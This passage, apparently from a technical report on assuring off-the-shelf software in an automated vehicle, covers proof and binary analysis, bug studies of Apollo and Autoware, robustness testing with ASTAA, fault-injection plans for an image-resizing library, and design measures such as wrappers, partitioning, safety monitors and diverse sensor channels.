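Someone still has to read the theorem, because a program that didn't compress the data at all would satisfy it. The proof covers the new Lean version, but most products still contain the original in C. The proof also assumes that Lean's own run-time software is correct, and later tests with random inputs found a memory error in that software.

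Proof suits components whose correct behaviour can be defined exactly, such as resizing, colour conversion, decompression and message queues. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that nobody can define "pedestrian" that precisely for a perception system. They cite a 2017 project by Selsam, Liang and Dill that used a proof assistant to build a machine-learning system free of implementation errors. Such a proof can show that the training code calculates what its specification requires, but the trained model may still miss a pedestrian.

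### When the maker has only a compiled file

None of the source-based methods works directly on the example vehicle's compiled camera driver. If the driver's supplier were still in business, the maker could ask it for its analysis results, including the tool's settings and the reasons for dismissing each alarm. A supplier that won't release its code may let an independent assessor inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. The maker can also require in the contract that a third party keep a copy of the source and give it to the maker if the supplier closes.

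Without the source code, engineers can analyse the program's machine instructions. A *decompiler* turns these back into something like C, and AI systems can suggest names and explanations for the functions it recovers. Some sound tools also work on compiled programs. They can calculate the most stack memory a program will need or the longest time a function can take, although an engineer may have to specify the maximum number of times some loops can run.

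Compilation removes much of the information that other checks need. Suppose the driver's source code reserved 5,760 bytes for a row of pixels and placed a one-byte error flag directly after it. Writing to byte 5,761 of the row is clearly a mistake in the source. In the compiled file, the row and the flag are neighbouring addresses, so an analyser that doesn't know where the row ends can't distinguish that write from a normal change to the flag.

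Analysing the compiled file can therefore reveal some faults in the driver and establish upper limits on the time and memory it uses, but it is unlikely to show that the driver always delivers the right frame. So the maker has to observe the driver while it runs, or design the vehicle so that a wrong frame does no harm.

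## Testing with bad inputs and injected faults

An engineer can run a component and watch what it does without its source code, so testing works for the compiled camera driver as well as for the resizing library. Nobody can try every possible input, but records of past bugs help engineers decide where to start.

### Where developers have found bugs

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs that the developers of Apollo and Autoware had fixed by July 2019. Bugs that fitted two categories are counted twice, so there were somewhat fewer than 499 separate bugs. The table's last column counts bugs with a direct effect on driving, such as a wrong speed or a failure to stop.

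| Part of the driving system | Bugs | Share | Bugs that affected driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 135 | 27.1% | 90 |
| Perception | 83 | 16.6% | 12 |
| Localization | 57 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Utilities and tools | 53 | 10.6% | 0 |
| Sensor calibration | 22 | 4.4% | 1 |
| Device drivers | 18 | 3.6% | 0 |
| Communication with the vehicle's controls | 14 | 2.8% | 3 |
| Middleware | 7 | 1.4% | 0 |
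| Everything else, including documentation | 110 | 22.0% | 21 |

Nearly all of these bugs are in ordinary code. None of the study's 13 causes is a badly trained network, and 28 of the 55 bugs in object detection were crashes or failures to compile.

Device drivers, sensor calibration and middleware handle data before it reaches a model. Of their 47 bugs, only one had a recorded effect on driving. Such bugs may be mostly harmless, or their effects may go unrecorded. A developer who fixes a device driver that corrupts frames can report the corruption without finding out how the vehicle would have responded to it.

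Wrong algorithms caused 27.9% of the bugs and wrong configuration caused 27.3%. More than half of the configuration bugs stopped the software from compiling or installing, so they were very unlikely to have reached vehicles on the road. Numerical mistakes (5.8%) and missing checks (4.0%) were less common, but tests with bad values should find them most easily.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,331 fixes in the same two systems, up to November 2023. Path planning again had the largest share, with 22.9% of the fixes. Another 13.6% corrected how data passes through the software, 7.3% changed configuration, 6.5% repaired the links between modules, and 3.6% updated outside libraries.

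In one example, a program keeps the latest signals from the vehicle's own perception and from an external source. When the perception data was too old, the program should have deleted it. Instead, it deleted the external signals and kept the outdated data, an error that even a perfectly trained model could not have prevented.

Chen and colleagues included only fixes that changed a single file. This leaves out faults that developers had to repair at both ends of a connection, so the 6.5% figure for links between modules is probably too low.

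### Failures that cross component boundaries

Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024), in *ROBUST*, recreated 221 bugs from seven systems built on ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2. Failures typically involved several components, but the repair was usually a few lines in one file. Very few repairs came with a test to catch the bug if it returned. Most of the seven systems are robots or robot drivers, such as those for industrial arms, so the results may not apply exactly to cars.

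Off-the-shelf parts add to the difficulty. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024) explains that they often depend on undocumented assumptions that no program checks, so a wrong setting may show up only in the field. *The Forgotten Case of the Dependency Bugs* (2020) estimates that up to 15% of reported ROS bugs concern dependencies between packages. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identifies 364 bugs in how components interact with each other, hardware or their surroundings, and finds that such bugs can affect both perception and planning.

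These failures are hard to explain even afterwards. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes driverless mining trucks operated by Volvo Autonomous Solutions. A problem in the trucks' driving software may come from a sensor, a delay between modules or a wrong setting. The researchers had AI agents investigate 12 past incidents, and in 10 of them the agents' three best explanations pointed to the faulty file. One human expert accepted at least one of the three explanations in only 4 cases and another did in 9, although both knew how the developers had fixed the fault.

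For the example vehicle, the engineer should therefore test more than the resizing library alone. The engineer should also put bad values into the data that passes between components and watch what the detector and the brakes do.

### How ASTAA tests a running robot

*Robustness testing* checks how well software copes with invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Testers traditionally call one function at a time with awkward values, such as the largest possible integer. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues explain in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018) that this works poorly for robots. A robot often has to start up and exchange several messages before it reaches a state worth testing, and its control software needs constant sensor feedback.

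Their tool, ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures), therefore tests the system while it runs. It intercepts the messages between programs, passes most of them on unchanged, and alters selected fields in the rest. Each alteration follows a rule that specifies a message type, channel, time interval, field and new value. In the example vehicle, one rule could set an object's speed to "not a number" (NaN) in every message from the tracker to the planner between 12.0 and 12.5 seconds. The new values come from a dictionary of exceptional values built up over years of testing.

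ASTAA then looks for crashes and for programs that stop responding. It also checks *safety invariants*, which are conditions that must always hold. A simple invariant limits one quantity, such as speed. A more complex one might require that the fans are never off for more than 10 seconds while the motors are on.

If a test fails and the system allows replay, ASTAA replays the recorded messages, removing some each time, until it finds the smallest set that still causes the failure. This gives the developer a short list of suspicious values instead of a long log.

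### What ASTAA found

The team at Carnegie Mellon University tested 17 systems over five years and could publish combined results for 11 projects, which covered more than 150 bugs. A single bad value in one field triggered 42% of these bugs, and another 22% required bad values in several fields of a single message.

This is useful when time is short. If a system has 40 message fields and the tester has 15 bad values for each, changing one field at a time takes 600 tests, while trying every pair of fields takes 175,500. But the 42% may be somewhat high, because this kind of search is more likely to find bugs that are easy to trigger.

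Of the 133 bugs that Hutchison and colleagues could classify by the messages needed to trigger them, 74 appeared only when particular normal messages came before or after the bad one. One bug appeared only when the vehicle was in reverse. The software recorded reverse speeds as negative and compared them directly with the speed limit, so any reverse speed seemed to be within the limit.

About 69% of all the bugs caused a crash or a hang. The share is that high mainly because many of the systems had no safety specification, so the testers could check for little besides crashes and hangs. In one system that had a specification, 64% of the bugs violated the specification without causing a crash or a hang.

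In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) report that 22 of 27 bugs in one unmanned ground vehicle were found only by invariant checks. The proportion was much lower for the drone software ArduPilot, at 2 of 16. The benefit depends on the system and on how many invariants the testers can write, but crash checks alone missed at least one safety problem in every system studied.

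Developers don't always believe such results. ASTAA found that one robot's arm could receive an unlimited negative angle and hit the robot's own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the bug by accident on the real robot and badly damaged an expensive tool at the end of the arm.

The method has an important gap for perception software. Hutchison and colleagues usually left timestamps alone, because a nonsensical timestamp tended to make the software reject the message before the test could reveal anything useful. But a timestamp that is off by 100 milliseconds looks normal, and the software will probably accept it. The same is true of an image shifted by one pixel. Tests of the example vehicle therefore need plausible wrong values as well as exceptional ones.

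### The robot that kept accelerating

One robot in the ASTAA study compared its current speed with a limit. When the speed was NaN, the comparison was always false, so the program never detected that the robot was too fast, and the robot sped up indefinitely.

Zizyte and colleagues found that negative or NaN speed commands broke the limits of several systems. They suspect that developers wrote the check as `!(speed < limit)`, where `!` means "not". That would explain the failures with negative speeds but not those with NaN, as the table shows for a limit of 2 metres per second.

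| Speed | `speed > limit` | `!(speed < limit)` | `!(abs(speed) <= limit)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Too fast | Too fast | Too fast |
| −3 | Within the limit | Within the limit | Too fast |
| NaN | Within the limit | Too fast | Too fast |

The simpler check in the second column would explain both failures. The check in the last column catches all three cases because it treats anything that isn't definitely within the limit as too fast.

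Bloomfield and colleagues cite this robot in the TIGARS report to show that "overflow errors within supporting software" can affect a trained model. The original account describes only an ordinary comparison between two numbers and doesn't mention a trained model or an overflow. The testers probably inserted the NaN themselves, since it is a standard entry in dictionaries of exceptional values. Hutchison and colleagues don't say whether the robot's own software could have produced one.

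The case is good evidence that one bad value in conventional code can cause dangerous motion, but it doesn't support the first TIGARS claim, that faults in supporting components change what trained models output. The image-preprocessing experiments and Tesla's 2021 recall support that claim much better. All of that evidence appeared after the TIGARS report, so "It has been demonstrated" was premature when the team wrote it in early 2020.

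The second TIGARS claim is that such effects are harder to predict in a trained model than in ordinary code. The accelerating robot is slight evidence against this. A speed check is very simple code, yet the developers of several robots failed to foresee how theirs would handle a NaN or a negative number.

### Injecting faults into a complete driving system

*Fault injection* means deliberately introducing a fault, such as a wrong value, a delay or a flipped bit, to see how the system responds. ASTAA does this by altering messages. Shahriar and colleagues did it by delaying lidar data, though they presented it as an attack. Zizyte and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires fault injection.

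A fault-injection campaign on a complete driving system normally starts with a fault-free run in a simulator. The engineers then repeat the run with one fault injected and compare the two. If the fault doesn't change the output, they call it *masked*. Otherwise it may crash the software, cause a wrong output that the vehicle tolerates, or create a hazard.

Many brief faults are likely to be masked. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the next frame arrives a thirtieth of a second later and the tracker can fill the gap. Whether a longer fault matters depends on the scene. If the example vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 15² / (2 × 6), or about 18.8 metres, to stop. A fault that delays braking by 0.3 seconds adds 4.5 metres, for a total of about 23.3 metres. The vehicle would still stop more than 6 metres short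 of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but it would hit one 22 metres ahead, whom it would have avoided without the fault.

Trying every fault in every scene isn't practical. A ten-minute drive at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames. With 20 fields to alter and 10 values for each, there are 3.6 million possible single-frame faults. Testing them all would take almost seven years at one minute of simulation per fault.

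In 2019 Saurabh Jha and colleagues presented DriveFI, a tool that searches for the dangerous combinations, and tested it on driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu. DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables influence one another, to predict which faults would leave the vehicle with less room than it needs to stop. It then simulates only those faults. DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

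The 561 faults show that dangerous combinations exist and give engineers specific cases to fix, but they don't show how common such faults are, because DriveFI was used to search for them. The random injections suggest that dangerous faults are rare among those the team sampled, but they can't show that there are none.

The limit follows from the same reasoning as the proven-in-use hours. If *n* random injections produce no hazard, the engineers can be 95% confident that the proportion of injections that would produce one is below about 3 / *n*, or 0.1% after 3,000 injections.

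This figure applies only to the faults and scenes they sampled from. It isn't a rate per hour of driving, which also depends on how often the faults occur. That frequency is usually unknown for a systematic fault, which may affect every frame once its conditions arise. *Empirical characterization of software bugs* (Zampetti, 2022) also cites research showing that the artificial bugs testers inject don't always represent real ones.

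The place where a campaign injects its faults also matters for the TIGARS claims. Changing the distance that the detector sends to the planner can show that a wrong distance is dangerous, but not that a fault in the resizing library would produce that distance. To test the whole chain, the engineer has to inject the fault before the detector and measure its effects at both the detector's output and the vehicle.

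A related method makes the driving conditions harder instead of changing the software. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveFuzz, which varies the route, weather, traffic and road friction in a simulator and favours changes that make the vehicle drive worse. DriveFuzz found 17 new bugs in Autoware and 13 in another driving system. It also found three in the simulator, so engineers should check whether the simulator caused a surprising failure.

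### A test plan for the image library

The plan below is for testing libresize, assuming it letterboxes each camera frame to fit the detector's 640 × 640 input. The limits are examples that a maker would replace with its own.

The first group of tests sends bad inputs to the library.

| Injected input | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Width of 0, 1, 1918 or 4,294,967,295 pixels | An error message, or a correct image for the widths that are valid |
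| A stated size of 1920 × 1080 with only enough data for 1280 × 720 | An error message |
| Rows of 5,888 bytes labelled as 5,760 | An error message if the total size reveals the mismatch |
| A missing frame | An error message, never the previous image |
| A scaling factor of zero, infinity or NaN | An error message |

A normal-looking image made from invalid data is a worse failure than a crash. The engineer should also check that the program calling the library reads the error message, rather than ignoring it and sending the old image to the detector.

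The second group assumes that the library has failed and replaces its output with a faulty image.

| Injected fault | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Image shifted up, down or sideways | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels |
| Different method of blending pixels | Each method the library offers |
| Red and blue exchanged | On or off |
| Brightness that wraps around from 255 to 0 | Adding 10, 50 or 100 |
| Wrong colour in the letterbox bars | Black, white |
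| Old image with a new timestamp | 1, 3 or 10 frames old |
| Top half of one frame and bottom half of the next | On or off |
| One flipped bit in a pixel | Random pixel and bit |

Each fault except the flipped bit should last one frame in some runs, ten frames in others, and the whole run in the rest. The faults that last the whole run matter most because they simulate a systematic fault.

The engineer then chooses about 50 simulated scenes. Most should leave little room for error, for example with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a stop sign in low sun. Some should contain nothing to brake for, because unnecessary emergency braking is dangerous too. Before injecting anything, the engineer runs each scene several times to measure how much the results vary on their own.

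#### Measuring the detector's output

For every frame, the test program runs the detector on both the correct and the faulty image and matches the boxes. It counts the objects that disappear, appear or change label, and records the longest run of frames in which the detector loses the same object. A reasonable limit for that run is three frames for any pedestrian, car or stop sign within 80 metres.

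The program should record how far the bottom of each box moves, since the vehicle uses that edge to estimate distance. With the camera 1.5 metres above a flat road and a 60-degree view, a pedestrian's feet at 60 metres appear about 14 pixels below the horizon in the small image. If the library shifts the image up by one pixel, the calculated distance increases to almost 65 metres. At 20 metres, the same shift adds only about half a metre. A one-pixel movement would barely change an accuracy score in either case.

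#### Measuring the vehicle's behaviour

The simulator needs to run the tracker, planner and brakes together, so that braking changes what the camera sees next. For each run, the engineer records when braking starts, how hard the vehicle brakes and how close it comes to the object. Kim and colleagues check for collisions, traffic violations and vehicles that stop moving altogether, which is a sensible minimum.

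The example vehicle also needs its own invariants. It must start braking within 0.3 seconds of when it does in the clean run, stop at least 2 metres before a pedestrian, and never brake hard when the road ahead is clear. The checks should treat NaN as a failure, because otherwise the test program could make the same mistake as the accelerating robot and report a pass.

Engineers need to measure both the detector's output and the vehicle's behavior, because a fault may shift hundreds of bounding boxes without affecting braking, or remove only one box at the moment the vehicle needs to brake for that object. If the vehicle brakes correctly even though the detector has lost a pedestrian, something else compensated, and the engineer should find out what it was before relying on it.

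#### Deciding when to stop

For the listed faults, testing ends when the engineer has run every value for every duration in every scene. If a fault has a size, such as a shift in pixels, the engineer also looks for the smallest size that breaks a limit. For example, if a shift of 2 pixels is harmless and a shift of 4 is not, the engineer tests 3 next. The team that qualifies the library then has a tolerance based on their actual detector and can require the library to stay well within it.

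Random bit flips cannot all be listed, so the engineer decides in advance how many to test. If 3,000 flips break no limit at the vehicle level, the calculation above gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such flips are hazardous in these scenes. If a flip breaks a limit, the engineer stops and finds the cause. After the repair, the count restarts from zero with new random flips, and the failed case becomes a permanent test. Continuing until the average looks good would invalidate the stated confidence.

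The same campaign could test the second TIGARS claim with little extra work. Before each run, engineers who know the system would write down what they expect the detector to do. They would do the same for comparable faults in the tracker, such as positions shifted by a fixed amount. If their predictions were much worse for the detector than for the tracker, that would be direct evidence that faults are harder to follow through a trained model.

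## Limiting how far a component must be trusted

If the maker keeps the example vehicle's camera driver despite the gaps in its evidence, the rest of the vehicle has to cope with wrong frames. Four design measures help, but each lets some faults through.

| Measure | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Checks around a component | Impossible or inconsistent values | Wrong values that look normal |
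| Partitioning | One component overwriting another's memory or using up its processor time | Wrong values sent through the normal outputs |
| Safety monitor | Dangerous behaviour that the monitor can recognise | Dangers it can't sense, and its own false alarms |
| Diverse channels | Faults in one channel | Faults that the channels share |

### Checks around a component

A *wrapper* is a short piece of code that checks data entering or leaving a component. Hutchison and colleagues, who built the stress-testing tool ASTAA, describe two kinds. A *sanitization wrapper* checks one value at a time and might reject a NaN or a negative width. A *consistency wrapper* compares several values, for example to check whether an image's width and height match the amount of data.

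They judged that sanitization wrappers would have prevented 58 of the bugs they found in robots, and consistency wrappers 40. Neither kind would have prevented another 14. One robot's code brought large angles into the normal range by repeatedly subtracting a full turn. If the angle was large enough, the subtraction was too small to change the stored number, so the loop never ended. An upper limit on the angle would have prevented this.

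If no bug is in both groups, wrappers would have stopped 98 of 112 bugs, or 88%. That is probably too optimistic for faults that reach a detector, because ASTAA finds bugs by sending exceptional values, which are what wrappers catch best. The team also based these figures on its judgement of each bug, rather than adding wrappers and repeating the tests. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar limit for statistical checks on camera images, which are good at finding sensor defects and unusual lighting but miss subtler changes.

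### Checks for the image library

Libresize letterboxes each frame, which leaves a picture of 640 × 360 pixels between two bars of 140 rows each. The first four checks in the table run before resizing, and the others run after it. The limits are examples.

| Check | Kind | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The frame is 1920 × 1080 pixels | Value | A damaged frame header |
| Bytes per row × 1080 equals the size of the data | Consistency | Unexpected padding, or an incomplete frame |
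| The capture time is later than the previous frame's and at most 100 ms ago | Consistency | A late or repeated frame |
| The frame's hash differs from those of the last ten frames | Consistency | An old frame with a new timestamp |
| The output is 640 × 640 pixels with three colours | Value | The wrong output format |
| The top and bottom 140 rows contain only the bar colour | Value | A picture that has moved up or down into a bar |
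| The picture's average red, green and blue are each within two steps of the original frame's | Consistency | Swapped colours, or brightness that wraps around |
| 100 random pixels are within one step of a separate calculation | Consistency | A half-pixel shift, or the wrong blending method |

The hash check works because sensor noise makes two live frames almost certain to differ. The last check is possible because the correct result of resizing can be calculated separately. Suppose a fault changes 5% of the pixels by more than one step, mostly at edges. The probability that none of 100 randomly chosen pixels is affected is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%, so the wrapper would probably find the fault in the first frame. It would not find a mistake that the separate calculation also contains.

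When a check fails, the wrapper should discard the frame and report the failure instead of guessing a replacement. For example, if a wrapper after the tracker replaced a NaN distance with zero, it would trigger emergency braking, and if it used the largest possible distance, a pedestrian would seem far away. The planner can tolerate one missing frame, but after several in a row the vehicle should slow down.

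A camera frame can pass every check and still be wrong. New firmware might have changed the exposure, or the camera's driver software might have stamped a late frame with its arrival time instead of its capture time.

### Partitioning

Checking libresize's output doesn't help if the library writes past the end of its memory and changes the planner's data. Engineers use partitioning to achieve *freedom from interference*, which means a failure in one component can't cause a more critical one to violate its safety requirement. ISO 26262 covers interference through memory, processor time and communication.

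The operating system gives each program its own area of memory, and the processor blocks writes outside it. This protects the planner from libresize if the two run in separate programs. But a library normally runs inside the program that calls it, so libresize could still overwrite the detector's weights unless the maker moves it into its own program or makes the weights read-only.

Device drivers need more care because many operating systems run them inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the system, where a driver can overwrite almost anything. The maker could put the camera driver in a separate virtual machine or choose an operating system that runs drivers as ordinary programs. Cameras and GPUs can also write to memory directly, bypassing the processor's checks, so the vehicle's computer needs a second unit that restricts their access.

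The scheduler can reserve a share of processor time for each program. If it guarantees the planner 5 ms in every 33 ms frame period, an endless loop in libresize will make the vehicle lose its camera frames but won't take the planner's time. Programs on different processor cores still compete for access to memory, so engineers have to measure the planner's speed while the other programs are as busy as possible.

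For communication, the sender adds a sequence number and a checksum to each message, and the receiver sets a deadline. The receiver can then detect missing, repeated, damaged and late messages. But if libresize shifts the image before the sender calculates the checksum, these checks won't detect the shift, because the checksum will be correct for the shifted image.

Partitioning moves trust to the operating system or other software that enforces it. That software must meet the highest safety level required of any program it protects. A manufacturer can buy a certified product, though, which is easier than qualifying every library in the vehicle.

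### Safety monitors

A safety monitor is a simpler component that checks the main system's behaviour and can force a safe response. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) calls this arrangement a doer/checker pair. The doer drives the vehicle and can have a low integrity level. The checker is conventional software with a higher integrity level and is entirely responsible for safety. It only needs to check that the doer stays within a defined region of safe behaviour. Engineers can keep the checker simple by leaving some safe behaviour outside that region.

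In the example vehicle, the checker could calculate the stopping distance from the current speed and brake if the nearest obstacle is closer than that. This check doesn't depend on how the planner makes decisions.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) have written templates for safety arguments about such monitors, which may respond with anything from a temporary course correction or lower speed to a complete stop. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a monitor may contain faulty COTS libraries or finish its checks too late, and that one that intervenes too readily can make the rest of the system unsafe. They add that the monitor and the component it checks may fail together, for instance if both use the same input, and suggest giving the monitor a different kind of input and a separate computer.

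A monitor is therefore a supporting component too, and the TIGARS project had trouble with one in its test vehicle, a golf cart. The cart's lidar was meant to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that it sometimes missed them or measured their distance inaccurately. The cart also stopped much later than the lidar log indicated it should have.

A single false brake command always stopped the cart completely. One proposed fix is for the cart to react only after several brake commands in a row. This would reduce false stops, but waiting for three commands at ten per second would delay braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres.

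### Pony.ai's crash in Fremont

A false alarm from a diagnostic check led to a crash in Fremont, California, on 28 October 2021. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) gives the account of the vehicle's developer, Pony.ai. The check wrongly treated a tiny rounding difference as a mismatch in the vehicle's location and shut down the automated driving system. Less than 2.5 seconds later, the vehicle hit a street sign on the median.

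Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA, the vehicle was in driverless mode and had just turned right. Pony.ai corrected the code on the evening of the crash and updated all three affected systems the next day. Claims Journal (2022) reports that California suspended the company's permit for driverless testing that December. Pony.ai filed the recall report in March 2022, after NHTSA told the company it believed the software had a safety defect.

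Rounding makes exact comparisons unreliable. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test for exactly 0.3 fails. Pony.ai hasn't published the faulty code, but a location check can avoid this kind of error by ignoring differences too small to matter on the road, such as those under a centimetre.

The crash also shows that shutting down the driving software doesn't by itself bring a vehicle to a safe stop. Pony.ai attributes the collision to the vehicle's momentum after the shutdown. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle covers 25 metres in 2.5 seconds, and it still needs steering during or just after a turn. A monitor that can switch off the main system therefore needs a backup that can steer and brake.

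This is clear evidence that a fault in conventional code can cause a crash. It doesn't support the first TIGARS claim, because the fault shut down the driving system directly, without changing a trained model's output.

### Whether a simple monitor can judge perception

The checker in the example vehicle needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If this distance comes from the detector, the checker will approve a path through a pedestrian the detector has missed. Ferreira and colleagues criticise traditional monitors for often treating the output of perception as correct.

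Ferreira and colleagues doubt that simple sensor rules can solve the problem. A laser alone can't tell a pedestrian, for whom the vehicle should stop, from a moving car, for which it may only need to slow slightly. Stopping for everything would make the vehicle much less useful. Raw camera pixels are too complex for simple rules. They conclude that a monitor should examine the trained model's inputs, internal activity or outputs.

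Many monitors of that kind are trained models themselves. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that published results conflict and that several methods performed poorly when retested. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the dilemma in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Engineers can assure a simple but crude guard. Machine learning may let a guard perceive more, but nobody understands such a guard's behaviour well enough to assure it in the same way. Koopman recommends the doer/checker pair for planning, but his slide shows only three question marks in place of a method for validating machine-learned perception.

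Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, argue that a simple monitor can work if it has a smaller task. To avoid a collision, a vehicle has to locate an obstacle but doesn't have to identify it. The researchers looked at four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three, the system had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it had ignored a pedestrian after reclassifying them.

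Their monitor finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar points, using an algorithm with no trained parts. They derived how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at each distance. The monitor brakes only if the main system has missed an obstacle that the vehicle might hit before it can stop, which partly answers the objection about stopping for everything.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, in which 7,565 of the labelled obstacles posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison showed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and decided that it had detected those too. In 153 cases the label was too large or misplaced, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes.

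If the 7,565 labels were independent trials, zero misses would put the miss rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker because many labels show the same obstacle in successive frames.

The monitor can guarantee a stop only below a certain speed. If the vehicle brakes at *a*, the system takes *L* seconds to react, and it reliably detects obstacles at distance *D*, leaving out any safety margin, the maximum speed is

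*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h) for their simulated vehicle. The example vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared, has a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and has reliable detection at 30 metres, so its limit would be about 17.3 metres per second.

This guarantee covers stationary obstacles above a set height, and obstacles moving away. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car, and the monitor can't recognize stop signs. The guarantee assumes that messages always arrive fresh and complete, which the vehicle's partitioning would have to ensure. It limits missed obstacles but not false alarms.

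False alarms matter because a monitor that often stops the vehicle is hard to use. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compares several monitors designed to detect when perception is wrong. The one that improved safety most also made perception unavailable far more often than the researchers' own monitor did.

Bansal and colleagues make a good case that a simple monitor can judge whether something solid is in the way. Ferreira and colleagues' objection still applies to tasks that depend on knowing what an object is. The example vehicle has both kinds of task, so a lidar monitor would reduce how much the maker has to trust the camera driver, except to recognize stop signs.

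### Diverse channels and common-cause failure

Adding a lidar detector would give the example vehicle a second perception *channel*, a separate route from sensor to decision. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor that compares two such channels. It requires at least two different sources of sensor data to agree on the objects near the vehicle.

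When two channels disagree, the vehicle can't tell from the disagreement alone which is right. If it brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels do, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. Requiring both channels to agree reduces false alarms, but the vehicle then misses every obstacle that either channel misses.

A second channel helps less the more often the two channels fail together. A *common-cause failure* is a single event or fault that disables several channels, as happened to the two guidance computers on Ariane 5.

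Suppose each channel has a probability *p* of 10⁻⁵ of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. Now suppose that a fraction *β* of each channel's failures, here 2%, come from shared causes. The probability becomes

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 2 × 10⁻⁷ + about 10⁻¹⁰

The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2,000 times higher than if the channels failed independently. The second channel therefore makes a complete failure only about 50 times less likely, rather than 100,000 times. Eliminating coincidental failures would hardly change the total, but halving the shared fraction would halve it.

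A factor of 50 is realistic. Bloomfield and colleagues cite experiments in which many programmers solved the same problem separately. Using two of the programs together typically reduced failures by a factor of ten to a hundred. One explanation for why the reduction wasn't larger is that different developers make similar mistakes, because parts of the problem are hard for everyone.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn against simply multiplying failure rates, because engineers can't validate the assumption that the failures are independent. Showing a joint failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion hours without a joint failure. The fleet of 10,000 vehicles considered earlier would need 1,000 years to accumulate those hours.

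The overlap can also change when developers retrain one channel. In a TIGARS experiment on computer network traffic, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test items, the retrained classifier got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If retraining similarly made a camera detector start missing objects that the lidar also misses, the vehicle would have a new common failure even though the detector had improved on average.

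### Finding shared components

Engineers can use the inventory to look for shared causes of failure in, for example, the camera and lidar channels. They list everything each channel depends on, including indirect dependencies, and check which components appear in both lists. Comparing names alone isn't enough, because one channel may contain a vendored copy of a component under another name.

| Shared component | How it could affect both channels | Possible remedy |
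|---|---|---|
| Clock | Both sets of timestamps drift by the same amount | Check it against an independent clock |
| GPU driver | A crash stops both detectors | Run one channel without a GPU |
| Libresize | A fault shifts the camera frame and the top-down image that some lidar detectors use | Use a different library in one channel |
| Operating system | A freeze stops both programs | Put one channel on a separate computer with a different system |

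The geometric monitor in *Perception Simplex* is useful here because it needs neither a GPU nor an image library. Bansal and colleagues cite a time of 40 ms to process about 170,000 lidar points on one processor core of a small Nvidia computer.

Replacing every shared component would be expensive, and each replacement brings its own faults. The maker can start with components, such as the clock, that could give both channels wrong information at once without any warning.

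Engineers can't tell from a software inventory whether two sensors share a power supply or sit behind the same dirty windscreen, so they also have to trace the wiring and inspect the vehicle.

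## Building the argument and keeping it valid through updates

The maker now has a lot of evidence about libresize, including an SBOM entry, test results, static analysis reports and fault-injection runs. An assessor who receives all this without explanation can't tell which item supports which claim, so the assurance case has to make those connections.

### An argument for the image library

Bloomfield and colleagues build their argument templates from five kinds of step. *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise, and *decomposition* divides a claim into parts. *Substitution* transfers a claim from one object to an equivalent one. The fourth kind supports a claim by calculation or proof, and the fifth supports it directly with evidence. Each step can have a *side claim* that justifies it, for example by showing that the parts of a divided claim add up to the whole.

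The maker might begin with "libresize is acceptably safe", which is too vague to check. Concretion turns it into the top claim: "Faults in libresize 2.4.1, as installed in the example vehicle, will not make the vehicle break its braking limits." These limits come from the fault-injection plan and include stopping at least 2 metres before a pedestrian. Decomposition then splits the top claim into four subclaims. The evidence in the table is invented.

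| Subclaim | Evidence | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: the installed file is version 2.4.1, built from the reviewed source with the tested settings | SBOM entry and hash, two independent rebuilds, comparison of the release archive with the repository | Nobody knows how carefully the volunteers worked |
| Behaviour: every output pixel is within one brightness step of the correct value, and unused functions do no harm | Tests against a reference calculation, sound static analysis, a build without the unused functions | Engineers wrote the specification afterwards, from the code |
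| Effect on the model: errors of up to one step don't make the vehicle break its braking limits | Fault injection in 50 simulated scenes | The results apply to one version of the detector |
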